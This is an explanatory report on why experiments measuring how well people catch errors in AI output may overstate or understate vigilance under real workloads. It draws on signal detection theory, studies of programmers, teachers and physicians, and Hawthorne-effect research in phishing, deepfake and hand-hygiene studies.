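# Why Studies of Human Oversight of AI Can Overestimate Vigilance Under Real Workloads

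## What does a study of human oversight measure?

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written scan report is overseeing AI, and so is a programmer who reads a command before letting a software agent run it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

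Harm is hard to count in an experiment, so researchers tend to study one part of the job, which Gaube and colleagues call error detection. This means recognising that an output is inadequate and deciding whether to override it. An experimenter shows people AI output with known errors and counts how many they catch. People's own impressions of how well they did are unreliable, though quicker to collect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a laboratory study of people reviewing agent-written code, participants often felt highly confident just after missing a defect.

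The count describes how people did in the experiment, but employers, regulators and AI developers want to know how people do at work, where errors may be rare and the reviewing is ongoing. In psychology, vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom appears, and a short experiment full of errors may demand little of it.

### What reviewers do

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setup in which the agent asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. This was the default for individual and team subscribers until August 2026. A command might only list the contents of a folder, or it might delete the folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users face dozens or hundreds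 of important security decisions a day and approve 97% of requests. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may well be right, but an approval rate can't establish it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Checking a draft message to a patient involves more reading. A language model writes a reply to a patient's message on a hospital's website, and a clinician edits it, sends it unchanged or discards it. The clinician is looking for errors such as a wrong dose, or reassurance when the patient needs an urgent appointment. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports on 75 health professionals at a large New York health system. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and staff used 19.4% of the drafts.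 In the pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. A primary care physician typically gets through about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half each day, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, which works out at 36 seconds a message.

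Generated code is different again, because the reviewer may face hundreds of lines they didn't write. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents in their jobs, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One developer described going through the list of changes file by file, as for a colleague's code. Several complained that there was a lot of code and that they understood it only superficially because they hadn't written it. When they asked the agent to fix a problem, they felt they had to reread everything, since the agent might have changed other parts too. Thoroughness varied a lot among the developers. One read and approved every line of production code, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the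 code was correct.

What counts as a catch depends on the task. For a command, it is a refusal. For a patient message, it is an edit that removes the mistake, and for code, it is usually a repair. A physician who finds a draft slightly odd but sends it without correcting the mistake has missed the error.

### Counting errors

Suppose a reviewer flags or passes each of 1,000 items, 20 of which are wrong. The error prevalence is the share of items that are wrong, here 2%. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of wrong items that the reviewer flags. At a detection rate of 70%, the reviewer catches 14 errors and misses 6, so the miss rate is 30%. A false alarm is a correct item that the reviewer flags. The table assumes that the reviewer flags 5% of correct items.

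| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item is wrong | 14 (hits) | 6 (misses) | 20 |
| Item is correct | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

The escaped-error rate is the share of all items that pass review with an error. It equals prevalence times miss rate, so a prevalence of 2% and a miss rate of 30% give an escaped-error rate of 0.6%. Without review it would be 2%. This is the figure closest to actual harm, but it depends on both the AI's quality and the reviewer's. If the AI makes half as many errors and the miss rate stays the same, the escaped-error rate halves with no improvement in reviewing, though it is doubtful that the miss rate stays the same when errors become rare.

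Percentage correct, the most familiar score, is nearly useless here because someone who approved everything unread would score 98%, while the reviewer in the table, who judges 945 of the 1,000 items correctly, scores 94.5%. Only 14 of the reviewer's 63 flags point to a real error, so in the reviewer's experience, the AI usually turns out to have been right when they raise a concern.

### Skill and readiness to flag

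A detection rate of 70% can come from a reviewer who is good at telling errors from correct output and flags little, or from a poor one who flags a lot. Signal detection theory measures how well a reviewer makes that distinction separately from how readily they flag. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists industrial inspection and medical diagnosis among the theory's uses, and both resemble checking AI output.

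The theory supposes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, stronger for some items than for others. Items with errors give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap: some errors look fine and some correct items look suspicious. The reviewer flags an item when the impression exceeds a cut-off. In the simplest version, the impressions from correct items form a bell curve, and those from wrong items form a second bell curve of the same width, centred further up the scale. Two formulas then give the rates:

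hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell wrong items from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the curves. When c is zero, the reviewer has no bias towards flagging items or passing them. A reviewer with a positive c wants more evidence before flagging, and one with a negative c flags readily. Φ(x) is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

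If the midpoint between the two curves is zero, the curve for wrong items is centred at d′/2 and the curve for correct items at −d′/2. The hit rate is the area under the wrong-item curve above the cut-off c, which equals Φ(d′/2 − c) because a bell curve is symmetrical. The false-alarm rate is the corresponding area under the correct-item curve, Φ(−d′/2 − c). In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, d′ is 2 and c is −0.5, so the hit rate is Φ(1.5), or 93%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

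The reviewer in the table, with 70% hits and 5% false alarms, has a d′ of about 2.17 and a c of about 0.56. Moving the criterion while holding sensitivity fixed has a large effect:

| Criterion (c), with d′ = 2.17 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.56 | 70% | 5% |
| 1 | 53% | 2% |

The reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad is identical in all three rows. A person could therefore catch 86% of errors in a study and 53% at work just because they want more evidence before objecting at work. Similarly, Garland pointed out in 1949 that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov say this remained a mystery until researchers traced part of the disagreement to different criteria.

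Research on AI oversight has been late to separate reviewers' sensitivity (d′) from their threshold (c). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) notes that evaluations usually report accuracy or how often people agree with the AI, and that neither figure reveals a shift in the reviewer's threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does estimate d′ and c for overseers who accept or reject AI recommendations, but its overseers are themselves language models. Estimating either quantity requires both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and some studies report only one. For example, Anthropic's announcement gives the share of dangerous commands that its testers caught but no figure for the harmless commands they refused, so readers cannot tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or were very ready to approve.

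Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-width assumption the more questionable of the theory's two assumptions about the curves. When it fails, d′ changes with the criterion even though the overlap between the curves stays the same.

### The study session and the working day

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the field's empirical work as "controlled studies of mostly artificial verification tasks", and the rest as largely conceptual. Artificial tasks are reasonable in themselves, because an experimenter has to know where the errors are to count the misses. But a typical experimental session differs from a working day in at least five ways that could plausibly change the number of misses.

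| Feature | Typical study session | Working day |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of being studied | Participants know that researchers are recording what they do, and may know that they are supposed to find errors | Most decisions go unobserved |
| Error prevalence | High, so that a small number of items yields enough errors to count | Often low, and unknown to the reviewer |
| Session length | One short sitting | Hours at a time, day after day, in between other tasks |
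| Length and number of items | A few items, usually short | Dozens or hundreds, some of them very long |
| Consequences of a miss | None outside the study | A harmed patient, lost data or faulty software, and perhaps blame |

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues on patient messages shows how the gap arises. According to PCMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, and 4 of the drafts (22%) contained errors. At the everyday pace of 36 seconds a message, 18 messages would take a physician about eleven minutes. If one draft in a hundred were wrong, the physician would need to read around 400 to encounter four errors. Few researchers can pay doctors to do that, so the high error rate is close to a practical necessity.

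Not every study fits the middle column. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour, and each encountered a single dangerous command partway through a session. This is much closer to real work in prevalence and awareness, but further from it in consequences, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. Departures from real conditions can raise or lower measured vigilance. Knowing that someone is watching may make people more careful, while having nothing at stake may make them less so.

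The question is whether a detection rate measured in a study holds under real working conditions and, if not, how much higher or lower it is.

### Who relies on the answer

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, assumes that people can oversee AI effectively. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems to allow this oversight while they are in use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to watch for anomalies, override the system's output and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machine output. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article doesn't set a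 detection rate that oversight must reach to count as effective.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Most of the standards were still in development at that time. Providers who want to show that their system's oversight is effective will probably use measured detection rates, and most of the available ones come from studies.

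Developers use the same kind of figure to decide how much to automate. Anthropic supported its decision to let an automated classifier approve most commands partly with the finding that its testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, against 89% for the classifier. With a gap that wide, even a fairly large error in the human figure wouldn't change which did better, but it could when the rates are closer. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 20 errors, a study might find that human reviewers catch 70% of the errors, while an automated checker catches 60%. The organisation keeps its reviewers, expecting 6 errors to escape instead of 8. If the same people catch only 40% under a real workload, 12 errors escape, and the organisation has turned down the better checker. A study that underestimates reviewers can instead lead an organisation to replace people who were doing better than the machine.

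## What have recent studies of people reviewing AI output found?

In recent experiments, programmers, teachers and physicians who reviewed AI output let a large share of its errors through, often around half. Most of the sessions were short, and errors were common in most of them. The results can't be ranked against each other, because repairing a program, correcting a mark and reaching a diagnosis are different ways of catching an error.

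### Programmers checking AI-written code

*Looks Fine to Me* observed its participants more closely than the other experiments did. Researchers at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom described becoming "mindless" once the AI had proved reliable. They then ran a laboratory study in which 36 people worked with a coding agent while the researchers tracked their gaze with special glasses and recorded their screens, keystrokes and heart activity. All the participants knew at least basic Python, a programming language, and most rated themselves as intermediate.

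Each participant did six short tasks. In each one, they asked the agent to write a single function, and the agent put its code directly into their file. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it. They could submit their work only after it passed a set of automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

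The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, where the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it had a hidden defect, where the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find this by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, with one of each kind per round, and between the rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done.

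Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing code, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

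Few of the failures happened because participants did no checking of their own. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory check. In 23 cases the extra checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a wrong output, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and repaired it in 26 of those. Two more defects were repaired without a targeted test. Counting defects that were recognised but not repaired would raise the detection rate from 39% to 45%.

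Participants rarely knew they had failed, and rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Time on the task was a better guide, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. That doesn't show that slower reviewing catches more defects, because some of the extra time probably went on the repair. People who succeeded also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with more reading and thinking. Neither gaze nor heart measurements reliably separated success from failure.

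The detection rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Participants checked about as often as before, but they targeted and interpreted their checks better. One said that failing a task had suggested there might be "a trap in the questions". Practice may also explain part of the rise. The first-round figure seems the better guide to ordinary work, because few workplaces tell reviewers within the hour which errors they missed.

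The researchers also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Overall, it did not. Participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after. The timing seemed to matter, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Taken at face value, this means a single uneventful task was enough to remove the extra care, which would be a problem in any job where most tasks are uneventful.

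The evidence for this is limited. The 11 tasks came from six people and the 24 from twelve, so one or two unobservant participants could account for much of the gap. The 95% confidence intervals are under 1% to 41% for 1 in 11, and 29% to 71% for 12 in 24. Both are probably too narrow, because they treat two tasks by the same person as independent.

The two groups also faced different mixtures of tasks. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% by task, so a group that drew harder defects would look careless. The researchers allowed for this by comparing each result with the average for its task, and the difference remained (p = 0.020), but each average rests on only 11 or 12 attempts. In the six-person group, the hidden defect also always came last in its round. The researchers call the result suggestive.

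In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) used mistakes that language models had really made, rather than defects designed by researchers. They showed 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, ten short functions each. Every function came with an assertion, a line of code that states something that must be true when the function finishes and makes the program report an error if it is false. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, had written the assertions, and half of them were wrong. The participants judged whether each assertion described its function correctly.

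The programmers caught 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. In signal detection terms, these rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about 0.33. These figures are rough because they pool people and items that differed a great deal. The positive criterion means that the programmers leaned towards approving. Without that bias, they would have caught about 62% of the wrong assertions but also rejected 38% of the correct ones. Reluctance to object therefore explains some of the misses, but the larger problem was that the programmers were poor at telling correct assertions from wrong ones.

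Participants rarely caught some mistakes. For a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, 92% of participants accepted the correct assertion, but only 10% caught the incorrect one, which failed when the first list contained a repeated element. For another function, 82% caught the mistake. Confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether participants were right or wrong. AI-written explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall, and participants were less accurate with incomplete explanations than with exact ones.

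Kaufman and Murali used ten items because pilot participants began to lose attention after that. They received 106 submissions and kept 86, excluding people who failed any of three attention checks, and they discarded answers that took under 20 seconds. These choices make sense in a study of how well programmers understand code, but they also remove the hurried and inattentive reviewing that an employer would most want to know about, so 49% is best read as the rate for people who were paying attention.

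### Teachers and physicians

Reviewers had much less trouble understanding the material in a large experiment on grading. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise each, already marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. The others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, and asked what mark the work deserved.

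The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. If every teacher had left the 5 unchanged, the average distance would have been 3 points. With the harsh mark, it was 1.38 points when the mark was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 when it was labeled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points, an increase of 22%. With the lenient mark, the average distance was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference well within what chance could produce.

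Goulas and colleagues emphasise the extra deference to a harsh AI, but that effect is smaller than the error teachers left uncorrected under either label. Teachers left about half the error in the harsh case and more in the lenient one, on a task that came down to counting correct answers. Some of this may have been judgement instead of oversight failure. Several teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances, and a teacher who marks that way could settle on 6 without missing anything. The experiment also contained no correct marks, so it can't show how often the same teachers would have changed a fair one.

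*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, held from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

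Assessors who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the quality of the doctor's reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for doctors given sound advice and 73.3% for those given partly faulty advice. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the faulty-advice group.

These figures allow only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Suppose the two sets of cases were equally hard, and the doctors given some faulty advice did as well as the others on the three cases where their advice was sound. They would then have been right in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice and 90.5% of those with sound advice, since the two rates average to 76%.

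Even 62% probably overstates how often participants caught an error. About 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The rest could reach the right diagnosis without seeing the faulty recommendation.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much steeper drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists reason to trust the system before any error appeared, as people using such a system at work would normally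 have.

The most encouraging result comes from *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a study with no planted errors. Six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts, and the researchers audited 50 of the drafts and found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That is a detection rate of 83%, but with only one error and six physicians, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to over 99%. The error may also have been easy to spot for anyone who knew what treatment the patient had received.

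The audit also found six omissions, which show how hard it can be to say what counts as an error. When the same physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. If most doctors wouldn't have included the information anyway, a reviewer who fails to add it hasn't clearly made an error.

### Review in ordinary work

Studies of ordinary work seldom produce a detection rate, because nobody has a full list of the errors, but they do show what people review and how. In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, published in June 2026, the 17 developers described four kinds of oversight: restricting what the agent could do before giving it a task, planning the work with it, watching it while it ran, and reviewing the result afterwards. The experiments above cover only the last kind. A programmer who restricts the agent or corrects its plan may prevent an error that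 no later review would catch, so detection rates for finished code could understate how much protection people provide overall.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some relied on passing tests, which led to misses in *Looks Fine to Me*, where one participant said they had assumed the solution was correct because the checks passed. Of the developers interviewed, 12 worked with agents daily and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder. The interviews also record what developers believe they do, which may be more careful than what they actually do.

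Human reviewers appear less diligent in records of real software projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that other people can inspect before it is accepted. Of these, 12,975 (39%) had a recorded review, but in 7,625 of those the only reviewers were other software agents. People took part in the other 5,350, or 16% of all the pull requests. Reviewed pull requests received two or three comments on average, and 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent. The researchers note that project maintainers may read a change without commenting, so the true share that people looked at could be well above 16%.

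In an experiment, by contrast, nearly everyone looks at every item because the researchers have asked them to. A laboratory detection rate therefore mostly covers errors that someone has at least glanced at. If people on a project opened only half of the changes and caught 39% of the errors in those, they would catch about 20% of all errors, assuming that errors are equally common in the unopened changes.

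*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. The live pilots measured how many drafts clinicians used and how much they edited them. Heavy editing shows that clinicians engaged with the drafts, but not that they caught the errors, because a clinician can rewrite the tone of a message and leave a wrong dose in place.

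### Which working conditions the experiments reproduced

None of the experiments closely resembled a working day on all five features that distinguish it from a study session, and most did so on one at most.

Every participant knew they were in a study, but some were told more plainly than others to look for errors. Kaufman and Murali asked outright whether each assertion was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* the stated job was to deliver working features, and in the ChatGPT trial it was to diagnose patients, so checking the AI was incidental, as it often is at work. However, the glasses and the recording equipment made the setting less like ordinary work, and after the first round the programmers had good reason to suspect hidden defects. The teachers had to give their own mark, which invited them to question the existing one without telling them it was wrong.

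The discharge-note study had a realistic error prevalence. One of its 50 drafts contained a fabrication, and at most 14% contained an error if omissions are counted. In the experiments with programmers, teachers and physicians using ChatGPT, at least half of the material given to the people being tested was faulty. The share was 24% in the mammogram experiment and 22% in the patient-message experiment by Biro and colleagues, both well above what a clinician would tolerate from a tool in daily use. Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones, is another rare exception.

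No session with a known length lasted longer than 75 minutes. The hidden-defect tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* took just under eight minutes on average. At that pace, six tasks would take about 45 minutes, plus time for practice and questionnaires.

The items were mostly small as well. The programmers reviewed single functions or single assertions, while developers at work may face hundreds of lines. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had twelve and a half minutes per case, but a primary care physician spends only about 36 seconds on a patient message. Discharge notes, at least, are documents that physicians write every day.

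A miss in the planted-error experiments harmed nobody. Goulas and colleagues gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, and Kaufman and Murali gave each participant a $12 gift card. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if it mattered. The low stakes are a reason to suspect that some of the detection rates are too low, whereas the high prevalence of errors and the short sessions are usually taken as reasons to suspect they are too high.

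| Study | Participants | Items and time | Share with errors | Task and instructions | Errors caught | Working conditions reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 programmers | 6 tasks, about 45 minutes | 67%, half of them hidden | Deliver working code; automatic checks cover only the basics | 39% of hidden defects (28% in round one, 51% in round two) | Awareness, in part |
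| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | 10 assertions, 45–60 minutes | 50% | Judge whether each assertion is correct | 49% | None |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | 1 exercise in an online survey | 100% | Give the mark the work deserves; the existing mark comes from a colleague or an AI | About half of a harsh error corrected, on average | Awareness, in part |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians, 22 with faulty advice | 6 cases, 75 minutes | 50% for those with faulty advice | Diagnose each case; using ChatGPT is optional | Right diagnosis in about 62% of faulty-advice cases (estimate) | Awareness, in part |
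| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* | 6 physicians | 50 audited drafts | 2% fabrications, up to 14% with omissions | Write discharge notes from AI drafts | 5 of 6 physicians removed the one fabrication | Prevalence and type of document |

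## Do reviewers catch more errors when they know they are being studied?

The participants in all of these experiments knew they were in a study. The distortion this might cause is usually called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where researchers experimented on working conditions between 1924 and 1933. In the popular version, output rose whatever the researchers changed, because the workers knew they were being studied.

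The Hawthorne factory experiments are poor evidence that people work differently when they know they are being studied. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* that the last two of the six experiments don't fit this explanation, and that the workers were a small group of volunteers, some of whom the company removed for insubordination. Levitt and List reanalysed the original lighting data in 2011 and found only weak evidence that workers responded more to experimental changes in the light than to natural ones.

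### Watching, knowing and pleasing

The term "Hawthorne effect" also covers at least three things that could each raise a detection rate. Reviewers may work harder because someone is watching. They may know what to look for because the instructions told them. Or they may want to give the researchers the result the researchers seem to want. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) describes an explanation that combines the first and third, in which people who know they are being studied form beliefs about what the researchers expect and then conform to them. McCambridge and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed weren't designed to test this explanation.

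The difference matters to an employer who hopes to match a study's detection rate. A company can audit its reviewers and tell them which errors to look for. It can't easily reproduce a participant's wish to help the experimenter, though reviewers may feel something similar toward a manager.

Researchers can isolate the effect of being watched by recording some sessions openly and others covertly, with the same instructions in both. They can isolate the effect of knowing what is being measured by telling all participants that they are in a study but telling only half what it is about. Hiding the measured behaviour from participants is called masking, and it usually needs a cover story. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), 425 people played an office worker reading five emails, including one phishing email, a fraudulent message meant to trick the reader into giving something away.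 The instructions described the survey as a study of email habits and miscommunication and never mentioned security.

Even a simple cover story can change more than researchers intend. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), researchers told half of the developers that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks and the other half that it was about storing passwords securely. The second group read this in both the introduction and the task description, so their assignment was different too. Any gap between the groups would partly reflect the effect of a client asking for security.

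The desire to please the experimenter is the hardest motive to isolate, because every recruited participant may feel it. Researchers could hint to one group that they expect the AI to do well and to another that they expect it to do badly, then see whether the second group flags more outputs.

False alarms also help to distinguish the explanations. A reviewer who simply flags more items to be helpful catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Closer inspection can raise the reviewer's sensitivity (d′). If it rises from 2.17 to 2.67 for the reviewer in the earlier example, with the criterion unchanged, hits rise from 70% to 78% and false alarms fall from 5% to 3%. This test is imperfect because a reviewer who wants to please may also try harder, which would look like greater skill.

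### Telling people what to look for

The most direct test comes from phishing research. In *Phishing for the Truth* (2013), Parsons, McCormac and colleagues asked 117 people to role-play managing 50 emails, some genuine and some phishing. They told only half of the participants that the study was testing how well they could identify phishing emails. The informed half managed the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

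Parsons and colleagues found that the informed participants were better at telling phishing from genuine emails, and that a greater readiness to call an email phishing did not explain their advantage. In signal detection terms, the gain was in sensitivity rather than the criterion.

Both groups knew they were in a study, so being observed can't explain the difference between them. But the informed participants also knew what the researchers were measuring, and may have tried harder in order to please them. The extra time is probably part of the explanation too. If so, the advantage would shrink in workplaces where the pace is fixed. A physician with a full inbox, for example, can't slow down much, even after being told clearly what to look for.

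In a later paper on the experiment, *The design of phishing studies* (2015), Parsons and colleagues argued that studies which directly ask people to find phishing emails may not represent real users, who are rarely reminded of the risk. They also found that performance differed greatly by type of sender, so results from a handful of emails are unreliable. *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?* also reports that informed participants did better in a one-hour laboratory session, but it probably draws on the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication.

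How far this applies to AI oversight depends on the job. A doctor who uses AI drafts to answer messages is mainly trying to help patients, and looking for errors is incidental, much as it was for the uninformed half of the phishing study. Someone whose whole job is to approve AI output already knows it may be wrong, so they learn less from a study that mentions errors. But they rarely know which kind of error to expect, so a study that names the kind gives them an advantage they wouldn't have at work.

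Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues, in *Vision*, argue that announcing the topic of a phishing study makes participants more alert and leads researchers to misread the results, and that laboratory sessions also leave out the distractions and competing tasks of ordinary life. They address this with software that simulates a whole inbox, in which people sort emails as they normally would. *Revealing the Hidden Effects of Phishing Emails* (2023) describes a way to test the same people twice. Participants first sorted a boss's inbox into folders without knowing that the study was about phishing, then went through all the emails again and classified each as phishing or not. Comparing the two passes shows which phishing emails a person can recognise but didn't act on. However, repeating the emails also inflates performance on the second pass, because participants have already seen them all.

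### Warnings about fakes

Two studies of AI-generated images and video compared people before and after a warning, or with and without one. Neither shows as clear a gain in sensitivity as the phishing experiment.

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, recruited 1,093 people in the UK to watch five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Some saw only genuine clips, while for others the fourth clip was a deepfake, a realistic video made with AI. Among participants who got no warning, 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so the deepfake could have raised the figure by a few points at most.

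Another group learned beforehand what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five clips was fake. Only 21.6% of them picked out the deepfake and nothing else. The unwarned viewers counted in the 32.9% only had to notice something odd in any of the clips, while the warned viewers had to identify the deepfake without flagging a real clip, so the lower figure doesn't show that the warning made people worse.

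Of the warned viewers, 45% chose more than one clip as fake. Among those who chose exactly one, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice what guessing would produce. The share of warned viewers who identified the deepfake is therefore between 22% and 67%, depending on how many of those who chose several clips included it. Of all the warned viewers, 78% wrongly chose at least one genuine clip. The warning made people flag more clips, but it isn't clear whether it made them better at telling fake from real, because the unwarned viewers never had to judge each clip.

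Another result from Lewis and colleagues suggests that general awareness mostly affects the criterion. Among the unwarned viewers, those who had heard of deepfakes before the study were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd. They did so more often even when every clip was genuine, and including a deepfake did not significantly change how often they did. These results come from one high-quality deepfake of one famous actor, so a cruder fake might have produced different results.

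In the other study, described in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 17 radiologists rated the technical quality of X-ray images without knowing the study's real purpose. Some of the images were real and ChatGPT had generated the others. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% of the radiologists identified AI-generated images. After the researchers told them that the set contained synthetic images, the radiologists distinguished these from the real ones with an average accuracy of 75%.

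The 41% and 75% figures don't measure the same thing either, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of awareness. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) gives the 41% as seven of the 17 radiologists, so it is a share of people. The 75% is a share of images, and guessing would score about 50% because half of the study's images were real. With 17 people, the 95% confidence interval around 41% runs from 18% to 67%.

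The study does show that many of the radiologists had an ability they hadn't used. Ten of the 17 mentioned no synthetic images while they were rating quality, yet even the least accurate radiologist scored 58% once they knew what to look for. Some may have noticed oddly smooth bones and put them down to image processing. Everyone also completed the unaware stage first, so practice may have raised the later scores.

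### Working under observation

The best-known evidence that people behave differently under observation concerns hand washing in hospitals. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and secret observation at a large teaching hospital in Taiwan over 15 months. Official observers, mostly nurses, openly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands when they should have. Medical students on rotation did the same in secret, memorising short codes and writing them down later. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, location and time of day.

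| Group | Cleaned hands, open observation | Cleaned hands, secret observation | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 78.2% | 54.6% | 23.6 |
| Nurses | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Physicians | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Intensive care units | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
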